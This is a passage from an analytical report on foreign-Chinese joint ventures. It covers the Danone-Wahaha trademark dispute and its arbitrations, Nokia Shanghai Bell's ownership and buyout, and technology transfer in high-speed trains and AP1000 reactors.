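Wahaha's main defence was that Danone had known about the companies all along. It said that PricewaterhouseCoopers, the auditor Danone had appointed, disclosed the companies' dealings with the venture in its reports, and that Danone had stationed a finance director at Wahaha's headquarters. It also said the companies supplied capacity the venture lacked, which Wahaha had built itself because Danone preferred outside manufacturers to new production lines. It pointed to a 2005 amendment to the licence, which it said confirmed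 Wahaha Group as the owner of the trademark and let the group's other subsidiaries use it.

Danone probably knew that some of these companies existed, since they appeared in the audits. But it may have known of them as outside suppliers without knowing that they were selling to the venture's own customers and keeping the profit. Emmanuel Faber, who ran Danone's Asian business, said the diversion began slowly and sped up only in 2005. Even if he was right, Danone had been slow to investigate a partner it had left to run everything.

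Zong also accused Danone of competing with the venture. Danone had bought Robust, one of Wahaha's main rivals, and stakes in other drinks companies. In BeverageDaily's *Knives come out in Danone China dispute* (2007), Zong called the non-compete terms unfair for "imposing no restrictions on Danone itself". That may be a reasonable objection to the bargain, but in making it Zong conceded that the contract did restrict Wahaha.

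### Two arbitrations and a worldwide legal fight

On 9 May 2007 Danone filed for arbitration at the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce, as the joint venture contract required. On 4 June it filed a lawsuit in Los Angeles against companies linked to Zong's wife and daughter, asking for $100 million plus $25 million for every further month. Zong resigned as chairman within days and Danone replaced him with Faber, but this did not give Danone control of the company. Wahaha published letters from employees who wanted only "Chairman Zong", and 13 senior executives threatened to leave and join Zong in a new company.

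On 13 June, Wahaha opened a second arbitration in its home city, asking the Hangzhou Arbitration Commission to declare that the 1996 agreement to transfer the trademark was no longer in force. Bu notes controversy over whether Wahaha could do this when the main contract specified arbitration in Stockholm, but the Danone-controlled venture filed its own counterclaim in Hangzhou. In December 2007, the commission ruled that the transfer agreement had ended in December 1999 and that Danone's demand for the mark had come too late.

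The venture then asked the commission in Hangzhou for only the trademarks registered abroad, because the Trademark Office has no authority over those. The commission refused in September 2008, reasoning that a single contract covered all the marks and had ended as a whole. The Hangzhou Intermediate Court left both rulings in place, the second on 21 May 2009, according to PR Newswire's *Ownership of "Wahaha" Trademark Belongs to Wahaha Group* (2009), another Wahaha statement.

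Danone had some early success abroad in November 2007, when courts in the British Virgin Islands and Samoa froze the assets of offshore companies linked to Wahaha. But the British Virgin Islands court lifted its order a year later. Wahaha says the court found that Danone's lawyer had misled the court. It also says that a Californian court sent the dispute back to China and that French and Italian courts rejected Danone's claims. If so, local favouritism cannot explain all of Danone's defeats.

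In China, Wahaha used the rules on competition against Danone. Qin Peng, a Danone executive, sat on the board of a Wahaha venture in Shenyang and also chaired Robust. In June 2008 a Shenyang court ordered Qin to leave the venture's board, hand over 200,000 yuan of income and pay another 200,000 yuan in compensation, according to PR Newswire's *Wahaha Believes Arbitration in Stockholm Critical in Disputes with Danone*. The sum was trivial for Danone, but the ruling helped Wahaha argue that both partners had broken their commitments.

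The presidents of France and China both encouraged a settlement, according to *Match and Mismatch* (Krug and Rothlin, 2010), and the companies suspended their lawsuits in December 2007. The talks failed over price. Danone proposed listing all the Wahaha businesses as one company, with a guarantee that its share would be worth at least 50 billion yuan, according to Reuters' *China's Wahaha says Danone talks at impasse* (2008). Zong asked how anyone could guarantee a share price. A Wahaha lawyer told Khaleej Times that Danone had also offered to sell its stake for 17 to 20 billion yuan, but Wahaha would pay no more than 3.2 billion.

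### What the Stockholm tribunal granted and refused

The tribunal first ruled on temporary measures in July 2008. Danone had asked it to stop Wahaha from founding more companies or expanding the existing ones during the case. The tribunal refused, to avoid prejudging the main questions, but ordered Wahaha to give Danone free access to all the venture's premises. Both sides claimed victory. According to Danone, the tribunal also recognised that Wahaha had diverted dividends from the ventures as interest-free loans without the board's approval.

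The final hearing was due in January 2009, and the three arbitrators issued their award on 30 September. BAC, the Beijing Arbitration Commission, describes it as a confidential "partial" award of 294 pages. Bu gives the main points:

- Zong had breached the non-competition and confidentiality agreements.
- Zong had to stop using the Wahaha trademarks, and any other intellectual property belonging to the venture, without authorisation.
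- Zong had to transfer those rights to the venture or cause their transfer.
- The tribunal did not uphold the allegation that Zong had defrauded the ventures.

Danone had claimed up to €890 million for the 39 years left on the contract, but Bu mentions no award of damages. The tribunal may have left damages for a later stage, but the companies settled the same day.

Danone agreed to sell its 51% stake to its Chinese partners for €300 million (about $450 million), and both sides dropped all their legal proceedings. In a joint statement, reproduced in FoodIngredientsFirst's *Danone and Wahaha Group to End Joint Venture* (2009), the companies credited the support of both governments. By then Danone had filed about 30 lawsuits in seven countries, according to China Briefing's *Swedish Arbitration Court Rules in Favor of Danone*.

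The price was about 3.1 billion yuan, slightly less than Wahaha had offered in 2008, so winning in Stockholm seems not to have raised the value of Danone's stake. Danone did not lose money overall. It had invested less than 1.4 billion yuan by Wahaha's count, or more than 2.5 billion by Danone's, and Wahaha says Danone had already received 3.55 billion yuan in profits by 2007. But Danone gave up future profits from a business that had brought in 5 to 6% of its worldwide profits.

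### Why the award did not restore the business

An arbitration tribunal cannot seize a trademark or remove a manager, so the winner has to ask a court where the loser has its assets, in this case Hangzhou, to enforce the award. China has joined the New York Convention, the treaty under which courts in more than 135 countries recognise foreign awards. A court may refuse only on limited grounds, such as a departure from the procedure the parties agreed or a conflict with public policy, and it may not decide the case again.

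PepsiCo had recently won an arbitration in Stockholm but failed to enforce the award in China. Its partner in a Sichuan venture had originally belonged to the provincial radio and television bureau. In January 2005 a Stockholm tribunal let PepsiCo end its trademark licence and its contract to supply drink concentrate. But a court in Chengdu refused to enforce the award because PepsiCo had skipped the consultations that its contract required before arbitration. According to BAC, the Supreme People's Court had approved the refusal, as a reporting rule required. The case shows that this approval requirement did not always protect the foreign side. However, the refusal rested on a ground in the Convention, and one case does not show that Chinese courts usually refuse foreign awards.

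Danone also faced conflicting arbitration rulings. The Stockholm arbitrators had ordered Zong to transfer the trademarks to the venture, while the Hangzhou arbitrators had ruled that the agreement to transfer them ended in 1999. The Hangzhou court had already upheld the Hangzhou ruling twice. Ma Qiang, a trademark lawyer, said in China Law & Practice's *US court begins hearing Wahaha case* (2009) that Chinese courts would decide whether and how to enforce conflicting decisions. Even a court ruling in Danone's favor might not have been enough, because a transfer of a Chinese trademark also needs approval from the Trademark Office, which had refused twice.

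Even if Danone had got the trademark, it would have owned a brand and the factories inside the venture, while Zong's companies had their own factories and the managers, sales staff and many of the distributors were loyal to Zong. No court could order them to work for Danone. This problem would be worse in a joint AI project. Arbitrators could order a partner to delete copied model weights, but nobody could be sure that no copy remained.

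Dickinson thinks Danone should have insisted on choosing the general manager and keeping at least one of its own senior people involved in daily operations. It could then at least have spotted the parallel companies while they were small. Arm, the British chip designer, had a similar problem years later when the head of its Chinese venture refused to leave. But Faber argued that Wahaha had grown so large because Danone had let Zong "run the show". If Danone had supervised Zong closely, he might have built a smaller company or gone elsewhere.

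### How much of Wahaha the government owned

Different accounts of the dispute call Wahaha Group a state company, a private company or Zong's own company. Each description has some basis, because the group's ownership changed after the venture began. Hangzhou government (2018) traces the business to a sales department founded in 1987 for school-run enterprises in Shangcheng, a district of Hangzhou. In 1991 it took over a much larger state-owned cannery.

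| Date | Local government | Zong family | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996, when the venture began | 100% | None | None |
| After the reorganisation of about 1999–2000 | 46% | Part of the remaining 54% | Part of the remaining 54% |
| 2007, when the lawsuits began | 46% | Part of the remaining 54% | Part of the remaining 54% |
| 2025 | 46% | 29.4% | 24.6% |

The date of the reorganisation is approximate. A 2007 account says the group was wholly state-owned until 2000, but in KrASIA's *Who owns Wahaha?* a former worker describes buying shares in 1999. Early accounts name the city of Hangzhou as the owner. Caixin's *Wahaha Saga Exposes Cracks in China's Mixed-Ownership Model* (2025) more specifically identifies the shareholder as an investment company under the district's finance bureau. Dickinson says the group became private, which is right about who controlled it but leaves out the government's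 46% stake.

### A dispute with a founder, helped by the state

The parallel companies harmed the district as well as Danone. The district owned 46% of Wahaha Group, which gave it an indirect interest of roughly a fifth in the joint ventures. By Danone's count, only one of the 39 parallel companies had any state-owned shares, and 22 had neither state nor employee shareholders. The district therefore lost profits too each time Zong moved sales from the venture to a family company, which makes it unlikely that the state was directing the scheme to enrich itself.

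According to Caixin, the district did not object because it cared more about steady tax revenue than about its share of Wahaha's profit. The parallel companies paid taxes too. Thun considered a silent Chinese partner an advantage for Honda in Guangzhou, but in Danone's case the district's silence meant that none of the owners was watching the manager.

The state still strongly influenced the outcome. The Trademark Office's refusal gave Zong his best legal argument, which arbitrators and judges in Hangzhou accepted. According to KrASIA, local authorities publicly sided with Zong against what they called "foreign hostile takeovers of national brands". The central government was more cautious. Its commerce ministry mediated, and Danone said in 2007 that it appreciated the government's neutral stance, although it was unlikely to criticize the government while asking for its help.

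This looks like a dispute with a founder who had working control and gained a much stronger position from the state's rules and local support. It is therefore weak evidence that a state owner will cheat its foreign partner, but better evidence that a foreign owner can't rely on the state's shareholding to keep the local manager honest, and may not get the state's help if the manager is dishonest.

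### Zong's daughter and the same trademark

After Zong died in 2024, his daughter, Zong Fuli, took over Wahaha Group and faced the opposite problem, because the family controlled production but not the brand. At the end of 2022, Wahaha Group and its subsidiaries accounted for only 0.4% of the wider Wahaha business's net profit, according to figures quoted by KrASIA. Most of the profit went through Hongsheng, Zong Fuli's own company and one of the companies Danone had sued in California. But Wahaha Group still owned the trademark, so the district had a say over the brand.

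In February 2025 Zong Fuli tried to move 387 trademarks from the group to Hangzhou Wahaha Food. KrASIA reports that the state shareholder found out and blocked the transfer as self-dealing, though Caixin treats this as an online rumour. Hangzhou Wahaha Food was probably the same company as the original Danone venture of that name, which was meant to receive the trademark in 1996. Zong Fuli now owned 51% of the company, the same share Danone once held in the venture.

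Zong Fuli might have overcome this resistance with a majority of the shares. Her father had started buying back the employees' 24.6% in 2018, and adding it to the family's 29.4% would make 54%. GMT8 Press' *Wahaha* (2025) reports that Zong Fuli had become the only member of the employee share plan. But former employees sued over the price, and the shares stayed registered to the employees' association. Even a majority might not have been enough, since any use of the trademark required the unanimous approval of Wahaha Group's shareholders, according to an internal Hongsheng memo.

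Zong Fuli resigned from Wahaha on 12 September 2025 and planned to sell the drinks under a new name, Waxiaozong. Distributors hesitated to pay deposits for an unknown brand, and Hongsheng dropped the plan after 41 days. Hongsheng went on selling Wahaha drinks in 2026, according to *从“娃小宗”到KELLYONE，宗馥莉不想再等下一个夏天* (叶, 2026). Zong Fuli had the factories but still needed the trademark, and even with the trademark, Danone would have needed the people who made and sold the drinks.

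The separation has continued. 第一财经's *宗馥莉再出手！停摆一年后，旗下自有品牌KELLYONE回归* (2026) reports that several of Zong Fuli's companies removed "Wahaha" from their names in the spring of 2026. Hongsheng also relaunched its own brand, KELLYONE, whose online shop took at most 100,000 yuan in three months, according to 凤凰网. 凤凰网 also cites an internal document showing Hongsheng's shipments to 9 May down 83% on the year before. In November 2026 several production lines stood idle at Wahaha's main base in Hangzhou, possibly because of a shortage of raw materials, according to Yicai Global's *Wahaha Shuts Multiple Production Lines at Chinese Drinks Giant’s Main Base* (2026).

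## Shanghai Bell: a telecoms venture owned by Western firms and the Chinese state

Danone's 51% gave it little power over the people who ran Wahaha. Alcatel and later Nokia held an even smaller majority of Shanghai Bell, 50% plus one share, but Nokia at least could choose the managers. The venture began by making telephone exchanges, which connect one caller's line to another's. It was China's first telecoms joint venture with a foreign company, according to Dou's 2025 article on the Nokia buyout, and governments on both sides originally owned part of it.

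### Two governments among the owners

The partners signed their contract in 1983 and formed Shanghai Bell in 1984. The manufacturing company of China's post and telecoms ministry owned about 60%. Bell Telephone Manufacturing, the Belgian subsidiary of the American conglomerate ITT, owned about 32%, and the Belgian government owned the other 8%.

The ministry also ran China's telephone network, so the venture's largest owner and its main customer belonged to the same part of the state. That gave the Chinese side more influence than its shares alone would have. By contrast, SAIC could help Volkswagen sell cars to Shanghai's taxi companies, but it did not control most of the car market.

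ITT's subsidiary contributed System 12, a digital exchange that switched calls with computer processors instead of the moving parts used in older exchanges. China wanted to make the exchange's specialised chips as well as assemble the equipment. To make the chips, the venture needed approval from CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies controlled exports of strategic technology to communist countries.

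CoCom decisions had to be unanimous, so Belgium could not approve the transfer alone. But Belgium was a member, and as a shareholder it had a financial reason to argue for the venture there. Its 8% stake was too small to outvote the other owners, so its main value to them was probably diplomatic. CoCom eventually approved the transfer, at a time when Western governments were fairly relaxed about selling technology to China. A government shareholder might have achieved much less if the United States had firmly opposed the transfer.

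### How the know-how reached Chinese rivals

In *Knowledge diffusion, market segmentation and technological catch-up*, Mu and Lee (2005) trace how Chinese companies learned to make their own digital exchanges. They argue that know-how spread from Shanghai Bell to a Chinese research consortium, and from there to other manufacturers, including Huawei.

Knowledge could spread through the engineers Shanghai Bell trained. The company had to teach its own staff, and the telephone-office staff who would install and maintain System 12, how a digital exchange worked, and they could take that knowledge to another employer. Knowledge could also spread through suppliers, because making parts in China meant teaching local firms to meet the standards of digital equipment.

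In 1991 a consortium that included a military research institute in Zhengzhou and Shanghai Bell's own Chinese owner produced the HJD-04, the first large digital exchange designed in China. The Chinese owner shared in Shanghai Bell's profits while helping to develop a competing product. It did not need to copy Shanghai Bell's System 12 exchange to benefit from the venture, since even a general understanding of how such exchanges worked would have saved the designers time.

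The people who did the most with this knowledge worked at Huawei and ZTE, which owned no part of Shanghai Bell. Huawei was a private firm in Shenzhen, and ZTE had grown out of a factory under the aerospace ministry. Howell's argument about carmakers may help explain this, since neither company had joint-venture profits to lose by taking Shanghai Bell's customers.

### How much Huawei and ZTE owed to the venture

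Huawei and ZTE also did much research of their own. Huawei began by reselling imported office switchboards and put its earnings into designing exchanges. Its first large digital exchange, the C&C08, came out in the early 1990s, within a few years of the HJD-04, and ZTE followed with a digital exchange of its own.

Both companies also found customers whom the foreign suppliers had neglected. Shanghai Bell and the importers concentrated on big exchanges for cities. Rural telephone offices had less money and fewer lines, and they needed cheap equipment that could cope with unreliable power. Huawei sold to them first and moved into the cities later. Mu and Lee include this division of the market in their account, so it mostly complements their argument about know-how. *Path-following or Leapfrogging in Catching-up*, another study of the industry, also treats knowledge of the market as a factor.

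It is hard to say how much later Huawei would have succeeded without Shanghai Bell. China was importing telephone exchanges on a large scale, and by the late 1980s its network used eight systems from seven countries. Chinese engineers could have learned from any of them, although a customer usually learns less about a machine than the people who build it. Bai and colleagues compared the partner's products with other firms' products for cars, but we can't do the same here because the know-how was spreading through the whole industry.

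Shanghai Bell probably made it easier for Huawei and ZTE to learn how to design a digital exchange, but it explains much less of their later work in mobile networks. If access to foreign know-how had been decisive in mobile networks, we would expect Shanghai Bell to have stayed ahead, since it had the original technology and a foreign parent that kept supplying more. Instead, it lost most of its market to Huawei and ZTE.

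### What one extra share decided

When ITT sold its telecoms business to the French group that became Alcatel, the group acquired the Belgian subsidiary's stake in Shanghai Bell. In 2001 Alcatel agreed to raise that stake to 50% plus one share by buying out the Belgian government and acquiring some of the Chinese side's shares. The deal took effect in 2002 and left the Chinese government as the only government with a stake.

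| From | Western owners | Chinese state owners |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | ITT's Belgian subsidiary, about 32%; Belgian government, about 8% | About 60% |
| 2002 | Alcatel, 50% plus one share | The rest |
| 2017 | Nokia, 50% plus one share | China Huaxin, the rest |
| December 2025 | Nokia, 100% | None |

Nokia acquired the stake by buying Alcatel's successor, Alcatel-Lucent, and began running the venture together with its own Chinese business in January 2016. In May 2017 it signed an agreement with China Huaxin, the state holding company that owned the other shares, to merge the two businesses as Nokia Shanghai Bell. Huaxin belonged to China Poly Group, which answers to the central government.

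Nokia's extra share gave it the deciding vote on every question that needed a simple majority. Nokia also secured working control. Under the terms announced by Nokia (2017), the venture had a single management team, and its researchers followed Nokia's global procedures and product plans. This mattered because about 10,000 of its roughly 16,000 staff were researchers. The venture would also "support strategic initiatives of the Chinese government", but Nokia did not say which ones.

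Nokia (2025) explains in its annual report for 2024 that it treated the venture as a company it controlled because it could nominate the key managers and make operating decisions, and because its returns depended on the venture's performance. The extra share alone would not have given Nokia control. Nokia owned 51% of another venture, TD Tech, but did not count it as a subsidiary. In 2024 TD Tech sold its whole business to a group of buyers that included Huawei.

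Nokia still could not decide alone what happened to Shanghai Bell's profits, because paying them out required a resolution passed by more than two-thirds. The owners had agreed to distribute at least half of the available after-tax profit each year, but Nokia needed Huaxin's votes to take out more. This limit was substantial because the venture held €843 million in cash at the end of 2024, more than its sales for the year. Nokia included that cash in its group accounts but could not freely move it to Finland.

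### The option to sell

The 2017 agreement also gave each owner a way to end the joint ownership. Huaxin could require Nokia to buy all its shares, so it would not be stuck as a minority owner in a shrinking business. Nokia could require Huaxin to sell those shares, so Huaxin could not refuse to leave.

Nokia recorded the expected purchase price as a debt from the start, because Huaxin could demand the money. It also stopped allocating a share of the venture's profit to Huaxin in its accounts. Nokia therefore accounted for the venture as wholly owned eight years before it owned all of it, even though Huaxin could still block an extra dividend.

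Huaxin was free to sell by the end of 2023, but Nokia acted first, using its own right to buy in 2024 after the two had discussed the venture's future. The purchase closed on 12 December 2025. The rules on selling state property probably caused some of the delay, since Huaxin offered its stake on the Beijing Equity Exchange that November, at a listed price of 4.1 billion yuan.

The final payment was €501 million in cash, about the same as the listed price (Nokia, 2026). Huaxin's half of the venture's net assets had been worth about €531 million a year earlier, so Huaxin received little or nothing for future profits. That seems reasonable, because the venture's sales had fallen from €979 million in 2023 to €760 million in 2024, and its 2024 profit was only €11 million.

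Even with the option, Nokia faced hard bargaining, since it had to estimate the price from the venture's results and spare cash. But the option gave Nokia a much stronger position than Stellantis, whose partner denied having agreed to sell, or Danone, which spent two years in court before it sold its stake. Huaxin also had little reason to resist, because the business was shrinking and its most valuable asset was cash.

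### A state partner but no 5G orders

Nokia's biggest problem was that the state owned half of the venture but bought very little from it. In April 2020 China's three state-owned mobile operators held a tender for the main radio equipment in their new 5G networks, and Nokia won no share. An executive at the venture, quoted by the Chinese business site Huxiu, said Nokia had bid lower prices than Huawei and ZTE. But the operators wanted higher transmission power, faster installation and more adaptation to local needs, and Nokia was used to selling the same products worldwide.

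Nokia's control may have contributed to this. Nokia made the venture's researchers follow its global product plans, which kept its technology consistent but left them less freedom to design for Chinese customers. General Motors has instead let its Chinese engineers develop whole cars.

Nokia had hoped that the venture's status as a centrally owned state company would help it win business, according to a telecoms commentator on Huxiu. But Huaxin and the operators belonged to different state groups, so the dividend Huaxin received from the venture gave the operators no reason to choose equipment that suited them less well. In the 1980s the venture's Chinese owner had belonged to the ministry that ran the network. By 2020 the state was still both an owner and a customer, but through separate companies with different interests.

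Losing the tender also hurt Nokia's later business. The company turned to Chinese internet companies and power firms, whose orders were much smaller, and lost repair and maintenance work as its older 4G equipment went out of use. Its sales in Greater China, which includes Hong Kong and Taiwan, fell from almost €2.2 billion in 2018 to €913 million in 2025, according to ifeng's *裁员1600人！诺基亚关闭中国研发中心* (2026).

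Chinese retaliation for European limits on Huawei is another possible cause of the decline, though it is more plausible for later years than for the 2020 tender. Britain did not announce its ban on Huawei's 5G equipment until July of that year, and Sweden followed in October. China may have expected such bans, but Nokia's unsuitable products are a simpler explanation for the tender's outcome. The decline was also not limited to a venture with Huaxin, since the Chinese sales of Ericsson, Nokia's Swedish rival, fell by more than half between 2020 and 2025.

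In September 2025 Nokia executives said they had received notice that China would exclude the company on national security grounds, ifeng reports. Huaxin still owned almost half of the venture at the time. If the executives were right, Chinese officials regarded the company as foreign even though the Chinese government had a stake in the venture.

Nokia's chief executive, Justin Hotard, has argued for tighter limits on "high-risk" suppliers in Europe, asking why Europe should let them into its networks when Nokia's share of the Chinese market was below 3%. Nokia could gain from such limits, since European operators that drop Huawei have to buy from someone else. It could also lose some of its remaining Chinese sales as a result, but those are now small enough that Nokia may think the exchange worthwhile.

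### After the buyout

Nokia has used its full ownership to merge the Chinese business into its global operations. In July 2026 it raised its expected restructuring costs for the year from €250 million to €800 million, of which €350 million was for China. It hopes to save about €200 million by combining the operations. In August it confirmed plans to close its research centre in Hangzhou and cut about 1,600 jobs there. Some finance work has moved to India.

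Nokia probably had other reasons for buying out Huaxin besides preparing for mass layoffs, although a commentator on Huxiu thinks that was its only motive. Its workforce in Greater China had already fallen from 13,700 in 2020 to 7,200 in 2025, so shared ownership had not prevented deep cuts. Full ownership did make it easier to merge departments, and it gave Nokia access to the venture's cash without needing Huaxin's vote.

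The company in Shanghai has dropped "Bell" from its name. When reporters from IT Times visited its site in August 2026, several buildings on the northern side were dark and almost empty. One employee said one or two thousand people still worked for the company in Shanghai, and another expected 80% to 90% of the staff to lose their jobs. Nokia has not confirmed cuts on that scale.

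## High-speed rail and nuclear power: technology sold for market access

Nokia's state partner could not win Nokia orders from the state's own phone companies. The state had even more power as a customer in high-speed rail and nuclear power, because foreign companies had no private buyers in China for fast trains or reactors. Most deals in these industries were supply contracts and technology licences, in which the foreign company sold equipment or know-how but owned no part of the business that used it. Only a few were joint ventures, such as Bombardier's train factory in Qingdao and the company that runs the Taishan nuclear plant.

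The contracts are still useful evidence because they were part of the same technology-for-market bargain as the car ventures and they put a price on the technology. In 2021, the owners of the Taishan nuclear plant disagreed about whether to keep running a reactor with damaged fuel. This is the closest case in this record to a dispute over stopping a hazardous system.

### The 2004 train tender

In 2003 the Ministry of Railways was testing the China Star, a Chinese-designed train meant to reach 270 km/h. The project had a budget of 130 million yuan. Liu Zhijun became minister that March and soon dropped the train in favour of foreign technology, according to ChinaFile's *Railroaded into a Fast-Train Technology Trap*, an article by a reporter at the business magazine Caixin. Experts at a forum that year found "a significant gap" between the China Star and foreign trains, but one person who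 attended said Liu had invited only the experts he needed.

Liu's policy was "market access for technology transfer". The ministry was in a strong position to carry it out because it ran the railways and controlled most of the companies that made trains. The State Council also let it import technology with less supervision from the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency. The ministry acquired the technology and then assigned it to Chinese factories, so a foreign seller could not seek a better offer from another Chinese customer.

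In August 2004 three consortia won contracts for 200 km/h trains on five existing lines, according to The Japan Times' *Japan firms among winners of Chinese high speed rail upgrade* (2004). Kawasaki Heavy Industries led the Japanese companies, and the other foreign winners were Alstom of France and Bombardier of Canada. Each had to work with a Chinese manufacturer. The Japan Times put the total value at 1.34 trillion yen, while Metro Magazine's *Kawasaki, Alstom, Bombardier win China contracts* (2004) put it at about 100 billion yen ($914 million). Neither total fits well with Alstom's contract, which was worth $765 million for 60 trains.

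Each seller had a good reason to teach a future competitor for the sake of one order, even though these terms were bad for the sellers as a group. If Kawasaki had refused, the ministry could have bought more trains from Alstom and Bombardier. Kawasaki would then have lost the order and still faced a Chinese competitor, taught by one of its rivals. Refusing would have protected Kawasaki only if the others had refused too.

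Siemens, the German engineering company, held out for more and lost the first round. It asked for €390 million for the rights to one technology, according to Caixin's sources, and the ministry offered no more than €150 million. Siemens later cut its fee to €80 million. If these figures cover the same rights, that was €70 million less than the ministry had once been willing to pay.

Siemens did get a €750 million contract for trains and components, not counting the technology rights. It also led a German consortium that won a 12 billion yuan contract for the new line between Beijing and Tianjin, for which bidding opened in November 2006. Returning may therefore have been good business for Siemens, even on the worse terms. The ministry often cited the Siemens negotiation as proof that its strategy worked, which is a reason for some caution about the details.

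In 2004 the planning agency allowed Knorr-Bremse, a German maker of train brakes, to build a wholly owned factory in Suzhou without transferring its technology. By 2012 it had supplied 80% of the brake components on China's fast trains. Caixin's article gives no reason for this exception. The company may have had so few serious rivals in high-speed brakes that the ministry could not threaten to buy elsewhere.

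### What the train makers handed over

The four train makers passed their technology to different Chinese factories. Most of these belonged to CSR or CNR, the two train-making groups owned by the central government.

| Foreign company | Who received the technology | Early orders |
|---|---|---|
| Kawasaki | Sifang, part of CSR | 60 eight-car trains, October 2004 |
| Alstom | Changchun, part of CNR | 60 trains, October 2004 |
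| Bombardier | Its own joint venture in Qingdao | A share of the 2004 tender |
| Siemens | Tangshan, part of CNR | Trains and components worth €750 million |

Kawasaki and Sifang based their trains on the E2-1000, a Japanese bullet train, according to Kawasaki (2004). Kawasaki managed the overall design and manufacture. Alstom agreed to transfer enough technology for 51 of its 60 trains, according to Progressive Railroading's *Chinese railway ministry awards ALSTOM contracts worth more than $1 billion* (2004). The Chinese factories generally assembled the trains from foreign blueprints while foreign engineers oversaw the work.

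The ministry paid little for the technology itself. Officials put the fees at 2.3 billion yuan, or roughly $300 million, while Jin Luzhong, a former science official, put them at $500 million by the end of 2006. Jin also said the ministry spent 55.3 billion yuan in 2006 on 280 complete trains from French, German and Japanese companies, far more than either estimate of the fees. The sellers probably accepted low fees because they expected to make their money on trains and parts.

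Bombardier's joint venture gave it a share of later orders. The ministry eventually ordered 80 trains from the venture, each designed for up to 380 km/h, in a contract worth an estimated 27.4 billion yuan. Bombardier put its own share at 13.5 billion yuan, almost half. A company that had only licensed a design could hope to sell parts for the next generation of trains, but it had no stake in the factory that built them.

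Chinese engineers disagreed with the ministry about how much they had learned. Liu Youmei, the chief engineer of the China Star, said that Chinese companies had gained better access to intellectual property "but we don't understand the core technology". A factory can learn to build a train from drawings without learning why the designers chose a particular suspension or control system, which it needs to know to design a faster train. Liu was not a neutral judge, having lost a project to the foreign companies. Caixin's article also appeared after the minister had lost his job on corruption charges in 2011, which made it easier to criticise his policy.

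Zhuzhou, long a leader in Chinese research on trains, may have gained the least of the Chinese companies. By 2012 it had received none of the foreign technology. The ministry chose the first recipients and passed over Zhuzhou, which might have understood the technology best. In the car industry, by contrast, know-how spread partly as workers and suppliers moved between firms.

### Kawasaki and the redesigned trains

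China soon wanted faster trains on new lines, and its manufacturers developed the CRH380 family for the Beijing–Shanghai line, which opened in 2011. Some CRH380 models descend from Kawasaki's design and others from Siemens'. The 2009 plan was for the trains to run at 380 km/h and finish the journey in under four hours. Kawasaki's experts said trains could not sustain such speeds along the whole route.

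In 2010 Kawasaki said its lawyers were looking into whether CSR was using Kawasaki's patented technology in trains it could export. Kawasaki protested again when CSR sought foreign patents on the later trains. Chinese officials replied that their engineers had reworked the imported design so thoroughly that the new trains were Chinese products. The ministry also said in 2010 that it had paid 1.7 billion yuan for all the intellectual property needed to make the CRH380.

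Both sides could be partly right. An engineer who redesigns the nose, body and motors of a train may have invented something new, but the train can still contain older parts that someone else has patented. A patent on the improvements does not give the engineer permission to use those parts. To settle the question, a court would have had to compare the trains part by part and read the contracts, and no court seems to have done so.

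The dispute was mainly about exports. Kawasaki had agreed to let Chinese factories build trains for China, where it could not have sold many otherwise, but it didn't want to compete with those factories abroad. Siemens seems to have had a similar understanding. An engineer at one of its Chinese subsidiaries told Caixin that Siemens' contract with the ministry barred Chinese companies from using the transferred technology in trains for export. The engineer also described the CRH380 as a Siemens train with a reshaped nose.

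For some years, China had few high-speed train exports for the restriction to cover. According to Caixin, it had not exported any competitive high-speed trains by 2012, although Hong Kong had agreed to buy nine that could run at 350 km/h. Most of CSR's recent exports were intercity trains with a top speed of 160 km/h. China has since sold high-speed trains abroad, including those on Indonesia's Jakarta–Bandung line, which opened in 2023. Any export clauses still in force did not prevent that sale. They may have mattered less as Chinese engineers replaced the foreign parts of the design.

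### Westinghouse and the AP1000

China used much the same method to buy nuclear reactors. In December 2006 it chose the AP1000, designed by the American company Westinghouse, for four reactors. The buyer was the State Nuclear Power Technology Corporation (SNPTC), a central state company that the government had set up to establish the AP1000 in China and receive the technology, according to Modern Power Systems. The parties signed the main contracts on 24 July 2007. Westinghouse did not disclose the terms, but The Financial Express' *China N-power poised for export in 'self-reliance' bid* put the value at $5.3 billion. This was Westinghouse's first reactor order since 1987.

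That November China also bought two reactors and a long-term supply of uranium for €8 billion from Areva, the French company that had competed with Westinghouse. Officials of both companies said they had agreed to transfer technology to local suppliers. By buying from both, China got access to two advanced designs and did not have to rely on one supplier.

Westinghouse thought it had protected itself. Its senior vice-president, Dan Lipman, said in September 2007 that the Chinese "can't take our design and promote it; there are restrictions" (World Nuclear News, *Westinghouse words on tech transfer*, 2007). Westinghouse also expected the deal to give it a long-term role in the Chinese market, but Chinese statements on the day of the contracts emphasised self-sufficiency in nuclear technology (World Nuclear News, *Westinghouse works on Chinese contracts*).

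By December 2013 Chinese suppliers could make 80% of the AP1000's components, according to Chinese state media cited in the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese 3rd Generation Nuclear Technology Development*. SNPTC also worked with Westinghouse on the CAP1400, a larger reactor derived from the AP1000. NS Energy gives its output as 1,530 megawatts, compared with 1,250 for the AP1000.

In January 2012 the Chinese government announced that SNPTC had complete and independent property rights in the larger design, the CAP1400. Lipman's restrictions protected Westinghouse less than they seemed to, partly because they covered the AP1000, which remained Westinghouse's design, while SNPTC could claim the CAP1400 as its own. Westinghouse had helped to develop the CAP1400, so it presumably knew what it was giving up. Kawasaki, by contrast, objected when its customer claimed a redesigned train.

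In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and alleged that they had stolen designs for AP1000 pipes from Westinghouse. Westinghouse had already agreed to transfer technology to China, and it is hard to say how much the alleged theft added.

The deal did bring Westinghouse some later work. The company formed a joint venture with SNPTC, and in 2023 it won a contract to supply the control systems for two more Chinese reactors that use AP1000 technology, according to Westinghouse (2023). The contract did not cover whole reactors. Like Knorr-Bremse with its brakes, Westinghouse could still sell a specialised part that China had not fully replaced.

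A reactor licence can produce a rival without any theft or state pressure, as Westinghouse's earlier dealings with France show. The French reactor builder Framatome started by licensing Westinghouse's designs, and the French nuclear industry later competed with Westinghouse for Chinese orders. Atomic Insights' *Westinghouse Sold AP1000 Technology Developed With American Taxpayer Assistance to China* quotes a Financial Times interview in which a Westinghouse executive named Allen, asked about the risk of Chinese copying, recalled exchanging technology with the French decades earlier.

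### The leaking fuel at Taishan

Areva's two reactors are at Taishan, on the coast of Guangdong province about 130 kilometres from Hong Kong. They were the first EPRs, a French design of 1,750 megawatts, to operate anywhere. A joint venture called TNPJVC owns and operates the plant. China General Nuclear (CGN), which answers to the central government, holds 51%; Guangdong Energy Group, owned by the province, holds 19%; and the French state utility EDF holds 30%. EDF also controls Framatome, which designed the reactors and supplied their fuel.

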